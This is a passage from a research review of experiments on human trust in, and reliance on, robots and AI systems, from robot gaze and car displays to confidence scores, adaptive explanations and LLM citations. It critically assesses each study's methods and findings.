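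The experiment measured coordination, not trust, and reaching sooner is not always better. Moon and colleagues warn that a person who grabs an object before the robot is ready to let go may pull hard and drop or damage it. The PR2 always moved its arm to where it had looked, so participants never encountered a misleading gaze. *Deliberate Delays During Robot-to-Human Handovers Improve Compliance With Gaze Communication* (Admoni, Dragan and colleagues, 2014) found that people followed a robot's gaze more when the robot held on to an object until its gaze had finished. They complied even when this meant behaving counterintuitively. A robot's gaze can therefore change what people do as well as when they do it, which helps only if the robot is looking in the right place.

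Robots without heads can show their next target in other ways. In *Design and Implementation of a Human-Robot Joint Action Framework using Augmented Reality* (Chan, Crouch and colleagues, 2022), 37 people worked with a robot arm to move 15 blocks into two zones. Participants had to match each block to a zone, while the robot chose its zones at random. An augmented-reality headset highlighted the robot's chosen block and zone in yellow, then in red after three seconds, as the arm began to move. The headset also tracked participants' eyes, and if someone looked at a yellow block for 0.8 seconds, the robot chose another.

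The researchers tested the highlights and the eye tracking separately and together. The table shows average results, with trust items rated out of 10 and fluency out of 7.

| | Neither | Eye tracking only | Highlights only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Placing errors | 1.27 | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.19 |
| Completion time | 179.1 s | 180.9 s | 180.7 s | 178.3 s |
| Robot is predictable | 4.73 | 5.22 | 6.38 | 7.16 |
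| Robot is informative | 2.54 | 2.95 | 7.38 | 8.00 |
| Robot is reliable | 7.24 | 7.08 | 6.81 | 8.19 |
| Robot is dependable | 6.81 | 7.08 | 7.11 | 7.92 |
| Team worked fluently together | 5.05 | 4.67 | 5.43 | 5.73 |

Participants made a placing error when they put a block into the zone that the robot was using at that moment. They made significantly fewer of these errors with the full system than with neither feature or with eye tracking alone, but not significantly fewer than with highlights alone. Most of the benefit may therefore have come from seeing the robot's plan. The work took just as long in every condition.

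Chan and colleagues conclude that the system improved trust, but the individual items show a narrower effect. People who had both features found the robot significantly more predictable, informative and communicative than people who had neither, and were significantly more inclined to give feedback. They did not find it significantly more reliable or dependable. This makes sense because the highlights made the robot easier to anticipate but no better at moving blocks. The evidence on fluency was weak. The full system scored significantly higher than only one alternative, eye tracking alone, possibly because the eye tracker predicted the person's next block correctly only about half the time.

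### An attentive robot dog that makes mistakes

In *Cognitive Trust in HRI* (human-robot interaction), Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested whether a robot's attention to a person could make up for its poor performance. Eighty students each worked with a robotic dog in a 30-by-30-metre outdoor area. The student and the robot took turns searching for cubes printed with symbols, which the student used to decode a short message. Five of the ten cubes had symbols needed for the message. When the robot found a cube, it stood beside the cube and spun in place.

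The researchers varied the robot's competence and attentiveness, which gave four groups. The competent robot found useful cubes. The incompetent robot found one useful cube, and otherwise found no cubes or led the student to useless ones. The attentive robot followed the student during the student's turns and stayed close. It ran and hopped when the student found a useful cube, and shook and lowered its head when the cube was useless. The inattentive robot kept its distance and did not react.

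Each student then worked with the same robot on nine puzzles from Raven's Progressive Matrices, in which a person picks the shape that completes a pattern. The robot walked to one of four possible answers before the student chose. It gave correct answers to the first three puzzles, which were easy, and wrong answers to five of the remaining six. The researchers had told the students that the robot was still learning and might make mistakes. They gave no feedback on anyone's answers.

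After working with an incompetent robot, students followed its wrong answers more often if it had been attentive, but attentiveness made little difference if the robot had been competent. This interaction between competence and attentiveness was significant (p = 0.035), although the comparison between the two incompetent robots only just reached the usual threshold (p = 0.05). Neither competence nor attentiveness had a significant effect by itself.

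The questionnaire showed the same pattern more clearly (p < 0.001 for the interaction). Students rated the attentive but incompetent robot about as high on cognitive trust as the competent robots. The interview results were similar. The table shows how many of the students who discussed cognitive trust described a high level of it.

| Robot in the search task | High cognitive trust |
|---|---|
| Competent and attentive | 72% |
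| Competent and inattentive | 68% |
| Incompetent and attentive | 68% |
| Incompetent and inattentive | 30% |

The students had noticed the failures, since on a separate scale they rated the incompetent robots as less competent on average, at 5.5 out of 9 compared with 7.0. Some said they trusted the robot out of sympathy, comparing its mistakes with their own. Others took its social skill as a sign of general ability. One said, "It sensed me, it shows how sophisticated it is". Manor and colleagues suggest that people expect robots to be practical machines, so when a robot seems to care, it exceeds their expectations and they credit it with other abilities too.

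The students may also have had a better reason to trust the attentive robot than feeling cared for. It celebrated only when they found a useful cube and showed disappointment only when the cube was useless, so it appeared to recognise the right symbols every time. Even an attentive robot that searched badly therefore showed some relevant skill. An experiment in which the robot followed people without reacting to their finds, or reacted at random, could separate the two explanations. The study tested following, closeness, celebration and sympathy together, so gaze alone might have a much smaller effect.

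A hidden researcher controlled the robot remotely, so its attentive behaviour was probably smoother than a robot's own software would produce, and it did not reflect what information any software was using. The students had little at stake, and without feedback they could not discover that the advice worsened as the puzzles became harder. An operator who learns the outcomes might stop trusting an attentive robot when its advice is doubtful.

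Manor and colleagues measured how often students followed wrong answers, which is more useful than asking only whether people liked the robot. However, they did not compare this with how often students accepted right answers, so the experiment can't show whether attentiveness made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or more willing to accept any advice. The competent robot's success at finding cubes was weak evidence that it could solve abstract puzzles, yet students followed its wrong answers about as often as those of the attentive, incompetent robot. They seem to have carried trust from one task to another, whereas Lee and See recommend trust that is specific to the task.

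The researchers suggest using this effect in warehouses, where a robotic arm could lean, gaze and gesture cheerfully towards a worker to keep that person's trust despite occasional errors. This could help if workers would otherwise abandon a useful robot after one mistake, but it could make the robot more dangerous if the worker's job is to catch its errors.

### Other evidence that attentiveness passes for competence

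Manor and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by the same group, which used a much simpler robot that resembled a desk lamp. It looked and leaned towards people while they talked about their plans for the future. This raised cognitive trust, and participants said that its attentiveness implied it could handle complex tasks, although they had seen no evidence of whether it was competent. In the robot dog experiment, attentiveness made little difference when the robot performed well, so people may rely on such social cues mainly when they lack good evidence of ability or that evidence is disappointing.

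Fu, Abawi and Wermter (2023), in *The Robot in the Room*, found a similar effect in 50 people working in pairs. One person guided the other in fitting hidden objects into a shape sorter, while a humanoid robot named the object and watched. After each round, the guide rated the robot's behaviour as intelligent or random. Guides chose "intelligent" in about 70% of rounds when the robot had first looked at them and 59% when it had first looked at their partner, but the direction of its gaze made no significant difference to how quickly the pairs finished.

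Expressions after a failure can also restore some trust without improving performance. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025), 30 people asked a four-legged robot to fetch foam bricks and count those left in storage. The robot first succeeded and showed a happy face. It then failed, showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. In the delivery task, average trust on a 100-point scale fell from 76.5 after the success to 57.0 after the failure, then rose to 65.6 after the apology, recovering 44% of the loss. Warmth ratings recovered fully, but competence ratings recovered only partly.

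Participants therefore distinguished to some extent between a pleasant robot and a capable one. The apology may have caused only part of the recovery in trust. Every participant saw it, so the experiment could not show how much trust would have recovered without it. Naderi and colleagues also asked participants whether they would delegate a similar task again. This choice is a closer measure of reliance than a rating is, but it can show whether reliance is appropriate only if researchers compare it with the robot's chance of succeeding next time. The failures were scripted, so an apology gave participants no information about that chance.

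### What cars show their passengers

Displays inside automated cars are closer to the heatmaps and boxes of medical software, because they concern the road rather than the passenger. One approach colours the objects in the passenger's view using semantic segmentation, which assigns every pixel of a camera image to a category such as road, car or pedestrian. *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2025) calls this "saliency mapping", but the colours show what the software has recognised, not what influenced its decision, so a car may colour a cyclist correctly and still fail to brake.

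Colley, Eder and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load*, tested one of these displays with 32 people in a simulation and 41 people who watched a recorded drive. The display improved their situation awareness (their grasp of what was around the car and what was likely to happen), and their mental load stayed low. According to the research review in *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026), the display did not change trust. This is reasonable if passengers learnt more about the road but nothing that changed their view of how well the car drove.

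Other displays have raised trust. In *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?*, Colley, Krauß and colleagues (2021) tested four display designs against a no-display condition in a virtual-reality experiment with 20 people. All four designs raised trust, perceived safety and the car's perceived intelligence, with little difference between them. People may value receiving some explanation more than any particular content, although an experiment this small could easily miss differences between designs.

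In other studies, what a display shows about the car's reasoning does seem to matter. The 2026 review cites one in which showing the car's planned path raised trust, while showing where other road users would probably go increased mental load. *Investigating Explanations in Conditional and Highly Automated Driving* (2022) found the highest trust when explanations helped people comprehend a situation as well as perceive it, but these explanations also increased mental load. A planned path lets people anticipate an action, which makes it more like the highlights on Chan and colleagues' blocks than like a heatmap.

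Passengers may judge a car by the quality of its display. Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, found that people who disliked a display also thought less of the car's abilities. The researchers nevertheless saw signs of overtrust in general. People could therefore trust a good car too little because its display is clumsy, or miss a bad car's faults because its display is polished.

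A more revealing explanation can make passengers uneasy even if the car drives correctly. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) put 39 people in a driving simulator that gave spoken explanations. Specific explanations named what the car had detected, including any perception errors, which vague explanations concealed. Passengers felt less safe and more anxious when specific explanations revealed many errors rather than few. They also felt more inclined to take over than when they heard vague explanations.

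That reaction is appropriate if the mistakes predict bad driving. If the car has only mistaken a van for a bus, which rarely affects what it should do, a passenger who takes over may make the journey less safe. Omeiza and colleagues could measure only passengers' wish to take over, because the passengers had no way to do so.

There is little evidence on reliance itself. *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) notes that earlier research had not explored how wrong explanations affect reliance in automated vehicles. It proposes keeping the driving correct while varying the explanations, to separate people's reactions to bad explanations from their reactions to bad driving. Recent studies have followed people for longer, but often still measure opinions. *Longitudinal effects of visualizing uncertainty of situation detection and prediction* (Jansen, Colley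 and colleagues, 2025) tracked users' perceptions of such displays, and the 2026 experiment assessed the experience of 74 people over three days.

Reliance would be easier to measure among remote assistants, who help automated cars from a distance. *Visualizing Detection Algorithms of Highly Automated Vehicles* considers both boxes and coloured pixels for showing them what the system has detected, and warns that information about a system can cause overtrust and complacency. A remote assistant who sees every detected car outlined may not look for one the system missed, just as some readers of medical images did not look for unmarked cancers.

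### Signals that pedestrians follow

Pedestrians often check whether a driver has seen them, but an automated car may have no driver. Designers have proposed external displays as a substitute. The Mercedes F 015 concept car, for example, projects a crosswalk onto the road, and another design shows a smile on the front grille. These displays signal what the car will do, which is more useful than showing only that it has detected the pedestrian, because a car can detect someone and still drive on. If the signal is wrong, a pedestrian who believes it could be hit.

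In *Overtrust in External Cues of Automated Vehicles*, Holländer, Wintersberger and Butz (2019) tested a car's external display with 18 people in virtual reality. Each person tried to cross a road 12 times in front of an approaching car. The car showed a green walking figure if it was going to stop and a yellow hand if it was not. For half of the participants, the display was wrong on the ninth attempt.

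Participants followed the display on all 207 occasions when it was right. On the nine occasions when it was wrong, nobody crossed. Some stayed on the pavement when a car showed a green figure but kept going, so they can't have relied on the display alone. Others waited when a car showed a yellow hand but stopped, and told the experimenter that the hand was the reason. They relied too much on a wrong signal, though this only delayed them.

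The researchers' claim that participants overtrusted the display is based mainly on opinions. Trust in the display was high from the start, fell sharply on the ninth attempt and recovered on the tenth. At the end, only two of the nine people who had seen the fault said that the car had behaved unexpectedly. The quick recovery may be reasonable, because a display that has been right 11 times out of 12 is fairly reliable, but whether it is reliable enough depends on what happens when it fails.

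Holländer and colleagues also report that the two groups differed significantly in perceived safety and in confidence in the car, and they attribute this to the fault. But the group that saw the fault gave higher average ratings over the 12 attempts (4.01 out of 5 for confidence, compared with 3.56), which the fault can't explain. The drop on the ninth attempt is better evidence that the fault had an effect.

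*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (2020) provides stronger evidence from behaviour. In a pedestrian simulator, one group saw the car's external signal come on shortly before the car began to brake, and another saw it come on shortly after. When the signal first failed, 35% of the people in these two groups walked onto the road. The timing of the signal made no significant difference. Trust fell and perceived risk rose in trials where the signal failed, but by then some people had already stepped out. The study concludes that people may come to rely too much on such signals and too little on the car's motion.

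In *The Effect of eHMI Malfunctions on Younger and Elderly Pedestrians' Trust*, Hensch, Kreißig and colleagues (2022) studied faulty external signals with people of different ages. Their findings suggest that participants considered the car's movements as well as its signals. A pedestrian who waits until the car has visibly slowed can avoid being misled by a false signal that it will stop, but starts crossing later than a correct signal would allow.

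## Confidence, adaptive explanations and other ways to support appropriate reliance

A confidence score estimates how likely an answer is to be right, which is closer to what an operator needs than a display of where the evidence lies. In the chest X-ray study of error detection, confidence was a better guide to errors than the heatmap's location. In the BI-RADS 4 study, radiologists improved only when they saw the AI's prediction and certainty as well as the heatmap. A score takes little time to read, but it can mislead people when it doesn't match the AI's accuracy.

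### Confidence scores

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested how much this match matters. They asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants answered each puzzle alone, then saw a suggestion marked as high, medium or low confidence and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the suggestions so that half were right.

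On eight puzzles, confidence matched correctness, meaning it was high for a right suggestion or low for a wrong one. The reverse was true on seven puzzles, and confidence was medium on the remaining five. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the matched puzzles but by only 2 points on the mismatched ones. By the researchers' measure, participants relied on the AI appropriately in 47% of the matched cases and 25% of the mismatched ones.

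Low confidence was particularly harmful when the suggestion was correct, because people whose first answer was wrong rejected these suggestions much more often than they accepted them. Wrong suggestions also led more people to abandon correct answers when shown with high confidence than with low confidence, although most people kept theirs.

Fregosi and colleagues call the matched scores "calibrated" in a stricter sense than usual. An AI that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence is calibrated in the usual sense, but its scores don't help anyone tell a right answer from a wrong one. The experiment compared scores that were high when the AI was right and low when it was wrong with scores that did the reverse. A designer who corrects ordinary overconfidence should probably expect a smaller gain than 18 points.

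Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested how people perform when an AI's stated confidence doesn't match its accuracy. In their first experiment, 126 people identified cities in photographs with an AI that was right 70% of the time. Depending on the group, its average stated confidence was 60% (underconfident), 70% (calibrated) or 80% (overconfident). The calibrated AI raised people's accuracy by 11.9 percentage points, the underconfident AI by 6.5 and the overconfident AI by 7.2. Only 29% of the people with the underconfident AI and 26% of those with the overconfident one noticed the mismatch.

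In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers disclosed any mismatch between the AI's confidence and its accuracy, and gave feedback during a practice phase. About three quarters of participants then correctly recognised the AI as underconfident or overconfident. They followed less of the overconfident AI's wrong advice, which reduced over-reliance, but they also trusted its predictions less and rejected more of its correct advice, which increased under-reliance. As a result, their performance did not improve significantly.

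Correcting the scores themselves avoids that drawback, but developers need labelled cases like those the operators will see. The usual corrections also can't make a score better at separating right answers from wrong ones if they only raise or lower the numbers without changing the order of the cases.

### Learning what a signal means

People may be able to correct for a misleading confidence score if they get enough practice. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) had 200 people complete 50 rounds of a task. In each round, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw the AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence score. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so only the confidence score could help. The AI was right half the time.

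| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, first 10 rounds | Last 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People corrected almost completely for overconfidence and underconfidence, but they had much more trouble with the reversed signal. Of the participants who saw it, 44% did not learn to use it, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

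Li and Steyvers explain the difference with a model of learning. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is the person's own estimate of the chance that the AI is right, then

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w log(c / (1 − c))

where b is the person's baseline trust and w is the weight they give to the AI's confidence. After each round, the person compares v with the outcome g, which is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and adjusts both numbers:

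b ← b + α<sub>b</sub>(g − v)

w ← w + α<sub>w</sub>(g − v) log(c / (1 − c))

The learning rates α<sub>b</sub> and α<sub>w</sub> differ between people, and between rounds in which the AI was right and wrong. If b is 0.6 and w is 0.7, close to participants' average starting values, a person who sees the AI report 80% confidence puts the chance that it is right at about 83%. If the AI turns out to be wrong and both learning rates are 0.1, b falls to 0.52 and w to 0.59. The next time the AI reports 80% confidence, the person puts the chance that it is right at about 79%.

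To use a reversed signal, people have to bring w below zero, against their initial belief that confidence is a good sign. Among those who succeeded, w ended at an average of −2.15. Among the others, it ended near zero, which means they had learned to ignore the score but not to invert it.

These results suggest how people might learn to read an attention display, although the experiment included no heatmaps. Operators who see many cases and learn the outcomes soon afterwards could discover that they should give sensible-looking heatmaps less weight than they did at first. They would probably struggle to learn the relation if it were the opposite of what they expected, for example if well-placed heatmaps accompanied errors slightly more often than correct answers.

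Heatmaps would also be harder to learn from than these scores, because a score is a single number, while an operator would have to work out which feature of a heatmap to track. The scores in the experiment were unusually informative: an ideal observer could have used them to judge the AI correctly 97% of the time. Practice can't teach people to use a signal that is unrelated to correctness, and the heatmap's location was nearly unrelated to it in the chest X-ray study.

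The experiment took about nine minutes, but a radiologist may wait weeks to learn whether a finding was cancer. A hospital could shorten the wait by training staff on old cases with known outcomes, which would take staff time and require a new set of cases whenever the system changed.

### Explanations and pauses that depend on trust

A system can adjust what it shows people instead of waiting for them to adapt. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested this with laypeople answering science questions and doctors diagnosing patients from written symptoms. Each participant worked through 30 problems. For each one, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct one and then rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

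Doctors' trust in the AI predicted their mistakes on the next problem. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The adaptive system therefore tried to counter the person's current leaning. When trust was below 5, it added three or four sentences supporting the AI's answer. When trust was above 8, it added one or two reasons why the answer might be wrong. Otherwise it showed only the answer and the confidence score.

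Supporting reasons reduced inappropriate reliance by 9% to 38% when trust was low, depending on the task and the AI. Counter-reasons reduced it by 19% to 36% when trust was high. Inappropriate reliance here is the sum of the over-reliance and under-reliance rates, measured only on problems where the person's first answer differed from the AI's. The effect across all decisions was smaller.

Showing the same explanations on every problem worked less well. Always showing reasons to support the AI's answer made doctors less accurate, possibly because they then read many persuasive arguments for wrong answers. The adaptive approach also worked with a real language model, a small version of Llama 3.1. When trust was low, under-reliance fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and when trust was high, over-reliance fell from 56.4% to 42.4%.

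People had to wait 15 seconds before responding to a supporting explanation. The wait was meant to make them read the explanation, but some of the benefit may have come from the wait itself. People also had to rate their trust after every problem, because the researchers could not infer it well from behaviour. The researchers' best estimate correlated at only about 0.5 with people's ratings.

The rule also treats high trust as a problem even when the AI deserves it. An operator who rightly trusts a very accurate system would keep seeing reasons to doubt it, and might start rejecting correct answers. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest comparing trust with the AI's actual performance instead.

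Their last intervention was a 10-second pause. In one version, people whose trust was above 8 had to wait after seeing the AI's answer before they could decide, which reduced over-reliance. In another, people whose trust was below 5 saw a message that the AI was thinking before its answer appeared. This did not reduce under-reliance, and the message was false because the AI was doing no extra work. A pause seems to help when people have something to reconsider. Pausing on each of 300 cases a day would add 50 minutes to an operator's work, so designers have good reason to reserve pauses for cases where over-reliance is likely.

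### The Predictive Reliance Calibrator

A system can also predict whether a cue will help before showing it. Fukuchi and Yamada (2023), in *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction*, call their method the Predictive Reliance Calibrator. They had both worked on the drowsiness experiment with Maehigashi. Constant cues can annoy people, especially if a robot speaks them aloud, and people may stop noticing them. The method works as follows:

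1. The AI receives a task, estimates its chance of success, p, and prepares a cue, such as its confidence score.
2. A second model looks at the person's history with the AI, including earlier tasks, cues and decisions. It predicts the probability r that the person will hand over the task, once assuming that they see the cue and once assuming that they don't.
3. The method calculates the gap |r − p| for both cases.
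4. It shows the cue if doing so would shrink the gap by more than a set threshold. (The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, but its explanation and examples follow this rule.)
5. The person decides whether to do the task or hand it over, and the decision becomes part of the history.

In one case from the experiment, the AI had an 85.4% chance of success. The model predicted a 65.7% chance that the person would hand the task to the AI if they saw the cue, and a 34.9% chance if they did not. Showing the cue would narrow the gap between the AI's chance of success and the predicted chance of a handover from 50.5 to 19.7 percentage points, so the system showed it. The person correctly left the task to the AI.

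The task was to type the characters in 60 distorted images, the kind websites use to keep out automated programs. The AI read one style of image correctly 90% of the time, another 60% of the time and two others never. Fukuchi and Yamada trained the prediction model on the decisions of 151 people who had received cues at random, then tested the method on 52 others. People's choices matched the AI's abilities less well as the number of random cues fell, but the number made little difference when the cues were selected.

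The method therefore used fewer cues without making reliance worse, a more modest result than improving it. The task also suited the method, because people could learn to tell from an image's appearance whether the AI would succeed. Almost half of the 45 people who left comments mentioned features such as a blue background.

Developers must collect data on many people's decisions before the method can work, and a wrong prediction can withhold a cue when someone needs it. In one case, a participant watched the AI make three mistakes in a row and then did the fourth task alone, which was the right choice. For the fifth task, the model still predicted a chance of about 96% that the participant would hand it to the AI, with or without a cue, so the system showed no cue. The participant again did the task alone, although the AI would have succeeded this time. The method also ignores how good the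 person is at the task, so it can encourage people to keep tasks that the AI would do better.

In principle, the cue could be a heatmap that appears only when it would help the person rely on the AI appropriately. This approach is untested, and it would still require a good estimate of the AI's chance of success, which a heatmap does not provide.

### Written reasons and retrieved passages

Instead of a heatmap, language-model assistants usually offer a written justification, a passage from a source, or a record of the model's reasoning. Highlighted text is the closest equivalent to a heatmap. In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared highlighting with written explanations. They asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether tutors had praised students effectively. GPT-4 gave a verdict and, in some conditions, also highlighted the relevant words, explained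 the verdict, or did both.

Written reasons increased over-reliance and reduced under-reliance, so they made people more willing to follow the AI in general. Highlighting had no significant effect on either. Neither type of explanation made people more accurate than the verdict alone, but both increased the time per judgement from about 6 or 7 seconds to between 10 and 13. GPT-4 produced the highlights when asked to mark the text, so they didn't necessarily show what had determined its verdict.

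Another kind of text display marks the words a model is uncertain about. According to the research review in *PaperTrail* (2026), an earlier experiment found that these marks reduced over-reliance but often took extra time and did not reliably make reliance more appropriate.

Passages from a source let people check an answer themselves. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about wildlife conservation. About 70% of the answers were right. One group had the full article, another saw three passages that a search program had retrieved, and a third saw an AI's written reasons. The acceptance rates in the table are estimates calculated from each group's overall accuracy and acceptance.

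| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Time per correct judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 91% | 26% | 45.8 s |
| Retrieved passages | 84% | 19% | 33.0 s |
| AI's written reasons | 98% | 60% | 25.4 s |

Written reasons were the fastest to use and made people trust the AI most, but people who saw them missed most of the errors. Passages saved time and helped people catch most errors, but led to some under-reliance. For answers that summarised or combined several points, people who had the full article were more accurate than those who saw written reasons.

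Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, because most of the AI's answers were right. If acceptance rates stayed the same, showing people written reasons would lead to more correct judgements than showing them passages once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. But this would be because people accepted nearly everything, so their checking would serve little purpose.

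Giving reasons both for and against an AI's answer may be safer. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates difficult science and mathematics problems with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people.

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
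|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |
| Full reasoning record | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |

In Palod and colleagues' study, the gap between acceptance of right and wrong answers was just as large for people who saw the full reasoning record as for those who saw two-sided arguments. The figures therefore don't support the sharp contrast in the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments genuinely helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who saw two-sided arguments accepted the fewest wrong answers, but they also accepted fewer right answers than people who saw the full record or one-sided arguments. With groups this small, differences of a few points could easily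 be due to chance.

### Citations and the evidence behind an answer

People can use a citation by reading its source or by treating the citation's presence as a sign of quality. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) describes earlier studies in which people often did not open links to sources but engaged more with evidence shown alongside the answer. Treating a citation's presence as a sign of quality is risky, since *Verified Misguidance* (2026) found that 30.6% of the citations from language models with web search distorted their sources.

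Even people who read the evidence can misjudge it. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer questions about skin diseases on their own. The physicians then saw a language model's answer with passages from its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer and gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

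The sources had real diagnostic value. The model was right on 92.9% of questions when most physicians who rated the question saw support in at least one source, and on 65.8% otherwise. But support that a physician saw for a wrong answer was dangerous:

| | Physician saw support | Physician saw no support |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, switched to the model's right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
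| Right at first, kept own answer when the model was wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

A source that seems to support a wrong answer is similar to a heatmap that marks the right place for a wrong diagnosis. The second row is based on only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not control which sources seemed supportive. Some physicians may have been convinced by the answer first and then been more inclined to see the source as supporting it. Every physician saw sources, so the experiment can't show how much the sources added to the effect of the model's answer alone.

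Evidence may work better when it shows directly how the AI reached a claim. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that opened the steps of a data analysis. People who had the citations tended to rate correct claims as more accurate, and incorrect claims as less accurate, than people who saw no explanation. Such ratings of individual claims come closer to measuring appropriate reliance than a general trust rating does.

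*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied reliance among experienced quiz players with something at stake. Twenty-three players formed teams in two tournaments. On some questions, each team agreed on an initial answer, saw answers from two AI systems with confidence scores and explanations, then chose a final answer. Across 1,440 decisions, accuracy rose from 42.8% for initial answers to 81.7% for final answers, higher than the 77.6% that a team would have achieved by always picking the better AI answer.

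Confidence scores helped little when the systems disagreed, because the systems used them differently. Asked for the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table, one system answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other correctly answered nitrogen with 87%. When teams based their decisions on confidence scores, they were right only 52.3% of the time. A designer who shows several systems side by side therefore also has to put their scores on a common scale.

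Explanations that cited specific clues in the question were associated with 12% more appropriate switching, but those explanations may have come from better systems or accompanied easier questions. Players favoured explanations with quotations and wording similar to the question, whereas coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right. Only the use of evidence from the question was among the best predictors of both correctness and players' choices.

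Another option is to hide the AI's answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's top two answers did better on questions the model had got right, but not meaningfully better on those it had got wrong. People who instead answered smaller parts of the question, without seeing the model's answers, did not show this imbalance. They can't copy an error they haven't seen, but someone has to divide the task, and people have to do more of the work themselves.
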